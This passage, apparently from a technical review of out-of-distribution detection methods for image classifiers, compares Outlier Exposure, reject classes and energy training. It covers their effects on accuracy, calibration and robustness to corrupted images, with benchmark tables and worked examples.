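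Familiarity is a reasonable choice if the outliers resemble the unfamiliar inputs the classifier will encounter and come from the same source as the labelled data. The ImageNet animals are the closest example, since their outliers were other ImageNet classes. On photographs of flowers, the shared discriminator had an FPR95 of 10.1%, the product score 12.3% and Outlier Exposure 21.1%. But a reject class scored by familiarity did about the same as Outlier Exposure, at 20.7%.

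A discriminator also has a large advantage when few of the normal images have labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues kept labels for only one in ten CIFAR-10 images and used OpenImages as outliers. Outlier Exposure had an average FPR95 of 86.4%, compared with 29.7% for the shared network's product score. The shared network could train its discriminator on all 50,000 images, while the confidence loss has no target for unlabeled normal images. Energy training could in principle use the unlabeled images too, because its term for normal inputs does not depend on the class.

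If the outliers are labeled, a network can have several reject classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues describe a classifier of skin conditions whose outliers were images of other diseases, each with a known diagnosis. The classifier detected unseen diseases much better when it summed the probabilities of all the outlier diseases than when it treated them as a single class. The uniform penalty can't use such labels, because it gives every outlier the same target.

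For inputs with no natural bound, such as sensor readings, the reject class has stronger theoretical support, provided that the outliers surround the data. The evidence for this comes from two-dimensional experiments, so it is much weaker than the evidence on images.

The uniform penalty is the simplest choice when other software relies on the classifier's K probabilities. The network keeps the same K outputs, so any program that treats low confidence as a warning benefits without changes to its code. With a reject class, that program must handle an extra output. With energy training, it must read the logits, because the softmax confidence may stay high on inputs that the energy detector rejects.

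## Effects on accuracy, calibration and altered inputs

A program that uses a classifier's K probabilities needs good predictions on familiar inputs as well as low confidence on unfamiliar ones. Lee and colleagues warned that the uniform penalty might reduce accuracy, but they found no reduction in their experiments and attributed this to the flexibility of deep networks.

### Accuracy on ordinary test images

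A VGGNet classified 80.14% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly after ordinary training, 80.56% after training with house numbers as outliers, and 81.39% after training with generated outliers. The house-number classifier's accuracy stayed between 93.8% and 94.2% whichever outliers were used. With AlexNet, using house numbers as outliers lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 76.58% to 76.18%.

These networks were weak even without the penalty. The VGGNet misclassified about one in five CIFAR-10 images, whereas the ResNet-18 networks in recent benchmarks misclassify about one in twenty. A network with that much room to improve may benefit from almost any extra training signal. Lee and colleagues also reported the best test result for each method, so differences of a point or less mean little.

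Hendrycks and colleagues started from a stronger network, with an error of 5.16% on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning with outliers raised the error to 5.27%, while training with outliers from the start lowered it to 4.26%. They chose the penalty's weight to keep its effect on accuracy negligible.

The 2026 OpenOOD results of Wan and colleagues show small losses. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images, with standard deviations across runs.

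| Classes learned | Ordinary training | Outlier Exposure | Reject class (OCL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06 ± 0.30% | 94.63 ± 0.26% | 93.83 ± 0.32% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25 ± 0.10% | 76.84 ± 0.42% | 75.96 ± 0.20% |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.37 ± 0.08% | 85.78 ± 0.12% | 86.27 ± 0.09% |

On the two CIFAR tasks, Outlier Exposure lowered accuracy by about as much as accuracy varied between runs. On ImageNet-200, the drop was clearly larger than that variation. The reject class lowered accuracy by more than a point on both CIFAR tasks, but by almost nothing on ImageNet-200.

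Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, measured a larger drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10, from 95.45% to 94.16%, which means 28% more mistakes. But when they trained on only four of the ten classes, adding outliers raised accuracy from 96.6% to 98.3%. The penalty's effect on accuracy varies, but on standard benchmarks the drop is usually about a point or less.

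### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the predictions it makes with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. To measure this, researchers sort test inputs into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of inputs in each bin:

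ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Suppose a classifier has 95% confidence on 60 photographs and gets 54 of them (90%) right. It has 70% confidence on another 40 and gets 24 (60%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 10 points, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 points.

Lee and colleagues measured expected calibration error (ECE) with 20 bins, on in-distribution test images only. To correct overconfidence, they also tried temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one constant after training.

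| Training | ECE on CIFAR-10 | ECE on SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.45 | 5.30 |
| Joint confidence loss | 14.62 | 5.13 |
| Ordinary, with temperature scaling | 7.07 | 2.80 |
| Joint confidence loss, with temperature scaling | 6.19 | 1.39 |

The joint loss improved calibration in every comparison, but temperature scaling helped far more and needed no outliers. Part of the gain on CIFAR-10 may come from better accuracy. If the networks were overconfident in every bin, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. Under that assumption, the joint loss lowered average confidence from 98.6% to 96.0%, and the rise in accuracy accounts for about a third of the improvement in ECE.

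#### Counting unfamiliar inputs as mistakes

Hendrycks and colleagues tested calibration on equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs, and counted every answer to an OOD input as wrong. They used the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, which squares the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root. They applied temperature scaling to all the networks.

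| Classes learned | RMS error, ordinary | RMS error, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.3 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 9.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7 | 8.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0 | 6.9 |

These gains are weak evidence of better calibration on familiar inputs. A classifier that is 95% confident on every familiar input and right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated on those inputs. Suppose the test also includes an equal number of OOD inputs, on which every answer counts as wrong. If the classifier is 95% confident on them too, only 47.5% of its answers are right overall, and the RMS calibration error is 47.5 points. If the penalty lowers its confidence on the OOD inputs to 10%, the error falls to 7.1 points, even though its predictions on familiar inputs haven't changed.

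The remaining 7.1 points come from softmax, because a ten-class classifier's confidence can't fall below 10%. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore rescaled the confidence c to (c − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), where K is the number of classes, so that a uniform prediction counts as zero. With Outlier Exposure, this lowered the CIFAR-10 error further, from 9.3 to 6.7. Hendrycks and colleagues also report calibration errors of 9.50% for fine-tuning and 6.15% for training from scratch. These exactly match the FPR95 figures for the same two networks, so they were probably copied by mistake.

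A classifier can detect OOD inputs well and still be poorly calibrated. For example, a classifier with 99% confidence on every familiar input and 10% on every OOD input has a perfect AUROC, but if it gets only 80% of the familiar inputs right, its confidence on them is 19 points too high.

Calibration also depends on how common OOD inputs are at test time. In the earlier ten-class example, an input has an 80% chance of being in-distribution and, if it is, a 90% chance of belonging to its most likely class. The ideal classifier gives that class 74% confidence. If outliers appear at the rate implied by the loss, 72% of predictions on such inputs are correct. If outliers never appear, 90% are correct, and the classifier is underconfident by 16 points.

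### Accuracy on altered images

Classifiers in use also receive images of familiar objects altered by fog, poor focus or camera noise. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues tested how the uniform penalty affects classifiers under these covariate shifts. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, with and without outliers from TIN-597, the Tiny ImageNet extension that OpenOOD uses. Training lasted 100 epochs, with 256 outliers for every 128 labelled images and a penalty weight of 0.5. They averaged three runs of each method.

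They then measured accuracy on three sets of images that belong to CIFAR-10's classes but look different:

- STL-10, without its monkey class, which CIFAR-10 lacks
- CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes
- CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption to CIFAR-10 images, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression

The penalty reduced accuracy on these sets by over 10%. Li and colleagues also call the drop in accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images significant, although Wan and colleagues measured a drop of less than half a point with the same kind of network and outliers.

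The choice of test sets may have made the penalty look worse. The STL-10 photographs and most of those in CINIC-10 come from ImageNet, which is also the source of the outliers. A network that learned to recognize ImageNet pictures by their appearance would be unsure about an ImageNet photograph of a truck because it looks like the outliers. This overlap can't explain a loss on CIFAR-10-C, whose images are corrupted versions of CIFAR-10's own.

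Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, had found a similar loss of accuracy on images with added Gaussian noise. Their penalty, which they call entropy regularization, is the same cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. One of their outlier sets, ImageNet-RC, is a shrunken version of ImageNet.

| Classes learned | Outliers | Ordinary images: without penalty | Ordinary images: with penalty | Noisy images: without penalty | Noisy images: with penalty |
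|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | TIN-597 | 96.11% | 95.94% | 87.35% | 80.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-RC | 96.11% | 96.04% | 87.35% | 72.57% |
| CIFAR-100 | TIN-597 | 80.99% | 80.15% | 55.95% | 46.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-RC | 80.99% | 80.21% | 55.95% | 45.48% |
| ImageNet-200 | 800 other ImageNet classes | 85.15% | 84.92% | 74.84% | 74.75% |

Testing on ordinary images does not reveal the loss of accuracy on noisy ones. With ImageNet-RC as outliers, the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy fell by 0.07 percentage points on ordinary images and by almost 15 points on noisy images.

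#### How the penalty could cause the loss

The penalty can lower confidence without reducing accuracy, as long as it doesn't change which class gets the highest probability. For example, a classifier that gives a noisy image of a truck a probability of 11% for truck and 9.9% for each other class still classifies it correctly.

The penalty could plausibly make a classifier less robust to altered inputs by discouraging it from using features that outliers share. For example, if wheels help a network recognize trucks but many outliers also have wheels, the network may rely less on wheels and more on fine details that separate trucks from outliers. Those details help on clean images, but noise can destroy them. The penalty also shrinks the gaps between logits on images that resemble outliers, so a smaller disturbance may be enough to change their order.

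Zhang, Feng and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the conflict. In the notation used here, it bounds the average cross-entropy on altered images from below:

cross-entropy ≥ C − √2 · (E_OOD[KL(U ‖ P)])^(1/2) − 2d

E_OOD is an average over unfamiliar test inputs, and C is a constant that depends on the data and the kind of network. The distance d is large if the network could behave very differently on altered and unfamiliar inputs. Reducing the penalty on unfamiliar inputs raises the lower bound, so if d is small, the network can't be both uncertain about unfamiliar inputs and reliably right about altered ones.

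The theorem is weaker evidence than the experiments. It concerns cross-entropy, which can be high even when every answer is right, as in the example of the truck at 11%. A flexible network may also be able to treat unfamiliar and altered inputs very differently, in which case d is large and the bound is not very informative. Zhang, Feng and colleagues reply that some unfamiliar inputs closely resemble altered ones, but a few such inputs don't make the two distributions similar as a whole.

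An experiment that varied the penalty's weight for a CIFAR-10 classifier gives more direct evidence. It measured FPR95 as the share of OOD inputs accepted.

| Penalty weight | Error on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.55% | 35.15% |
| 0.0005 | 13.58% | 8.36% |
| 0.005 | 15.48% | 6.37% |
| 0.05 | 17.97% | 5.71% |
| 0.5 | 18.53% | 5.60% |

A weight of 0.0005 gives about nine tenths of the improvement in detection with less than half the increase in error. A user who cares about noisy images might therefore choose a much smaller weight than the usual 0.5. The paper describes the settings here as the same as in the main results, but the error without the penalty is 9.6% here and 12.7% there, so only comparisons within this table are safe.

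#### Keeping the class prediction unchanged

Another experiment added a term that keeps the network's predictions on outliers close to what they were before fine-tuning. With ImageNet-RC as outliers, accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images recovered from 72.57% to 87.41%, but FPR95 rose from 6.6% to 29.6%, erasing about two thirds of the gain in detection. The paper's text says that accuracy did not improve substantially, which contradicts these figures. The figures suggest that the push towards uniform predictions causes the drop in accuracy, rather than the mere presence of outliers in training.

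Zhang, Feng and colleagues therefore proposed decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), in which the detector uses the spread of a distribution instead of the confidence. Like Prior Networks, DUL treats the network's output as a Dirichlet distribution. On outliers, it spreads this distribution out while keeping its average, the ordinary class prediction, nearly unchanged. With ImageNet-RC, DUL reached 88.0% accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images and an FPR95 of 5.9%, better than the uniform penalty on both. However, software that reads only the class probabilities gets no warning about unfamiliar inputs.

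Changing the loss did not always prevent a drop in accuracy on noisy images. Energy training, which sets no uniform target, had 83.7% accuracy on noisy CIFAR-10 images with TIN-597 and 79.0% with ImageNet-RC, compared with 87.4% for ordinary training.

#### The exception on ImageNet-200

The ImageNet-200 classifier lost only 0.09 points on noisy images. Its outliers came from the same collection as its labelled images, so it could not separate the two by image quality or processing. The CIFAR classifiers could, and they may have learned to treat any departure from CIFAR's usual appearance as a sign of an outlier. Training a CIFAR classifier with outliers from CIFAR's own source and then testing it on noisy images would check this. A simpler explanation is that the penalty had little effect of any kind on ImageNet-200, where FPR95 fell only from 58.2% to 53.6%.

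Wang, Vaze and Han tested whether a detector can identify altered ImageNet pictures, scoring each picture by its largest logit. Ordinary training gave an AUROC of 67.9% for corrupted pictures and 86.7% for artistic renditions such as drawings. Outlier Exposure made detection worse at this scale, lowering these figures to 61.8% and 80.5% with photographs of places as outliers, and to 64.1% and 82.0% with photographs from a large web collection.

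### Which altered inputs should a detector reject?

The loss of accuracy matters most if the classifier should be classifying altered inputs, and researchers disagree about whether it should. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes studies that treat all altered images as in-distribution, others that treat them all as OOD, and a proposal by Averly and Chao to decide based on whether the model classifies the image correctly.

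Some alterations make an answer unsafe. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that alterations range from harmless corruption to artefacts that make the task impossible, with no universally agreed boundary between them. Wang, Vaze and Han give the example of a car whose vision system learned to recognize vehicles by day. The categories are the same at night, but a warning would be useful because the system may perform worse.

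Accuracy alone can exaggerate the harm, because it treats a low-confidence mistake, which can go to a person for checking, the same as a confident one that may go unnoticed. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that rival methods' predictions on noisy CIFAR-10 images had much higher entropy than DUL's, so many of their extra mistakes may have come with low confidence. But rejecting a slightly noisy photograph that an ordinary network would classify correctly is also a harm, and the accuracy figures do not show how often this happened.

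### Unusual features, uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues object more broadly that detectors based on classifiers don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. Some measure whether the input's features are far from those of the training data, and others measure whether the classifier is unsure of the label.

In the simplest example, a small network trained to distinguish CIFAR-10 automobiles from trucks classified many dogs as trucks, with confidences that overlapped those of real trucks. Nothing in its training required it to learn what separates a dog from a truck. A network's features can also fail to separate unfamiliar classes from familiar ones. A ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced almost the same features for dogs as for cats, and a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of only 53.7%.

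Familiar inputs can also have uncertain labels. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues tested how well logit-based detectors separated these photographs from pictures of unfamiliar classes, the AUROC was only about 60%. Larger models helped but did not remove the problem. A linear classifier trained directly to separate ImageNet from a difficult OOD set still had an AUROC below 95%, even with features from a very large model pretrained on internet-scale data.

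One of their examples is less convincing. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, and they count this as a failure. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples may be right by their own argument that models should cope with covariate shift.

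Modelling the training data directly does not solve the problem either, because familiarity depends on the ratio between the densities of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar ones a Gaussian with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the familiar data perfectly ranks inputs by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of about 85%. Moving the model's mean far to the left makes it fit the data badly but raises the AUROC to about 92%, because the model then ranks larger values as less familiar.

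This objection is strongest against detectors trained without outliers. The confidence loss does give the network information about a second distribution, and the ideal classifier's confidence depends partly on how familiar the input is. Li and colleagues reply that the features that separate training data from one set of outliers often fail to separate it from another. They found the same weakness in a reject class. A classifier trained to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as outliers, recognized bottles and cans as unfamiliar but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

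The best defence of these detectors is that an imperfect signal can still be useful. In Li and colleagues' own experiments, the uniform penalty improved detection of most sets of unfamiliar classes, though not of MNIST digits. They also accept that the user decides which differences count as OOD, so no detector could be right for every purpose. Label uncertainty is also relevant to someone who mainly wants to know whether to trust an answer. If a system sends an ambiguous but familiar photograph to a person, checking it may take only a few seconds.
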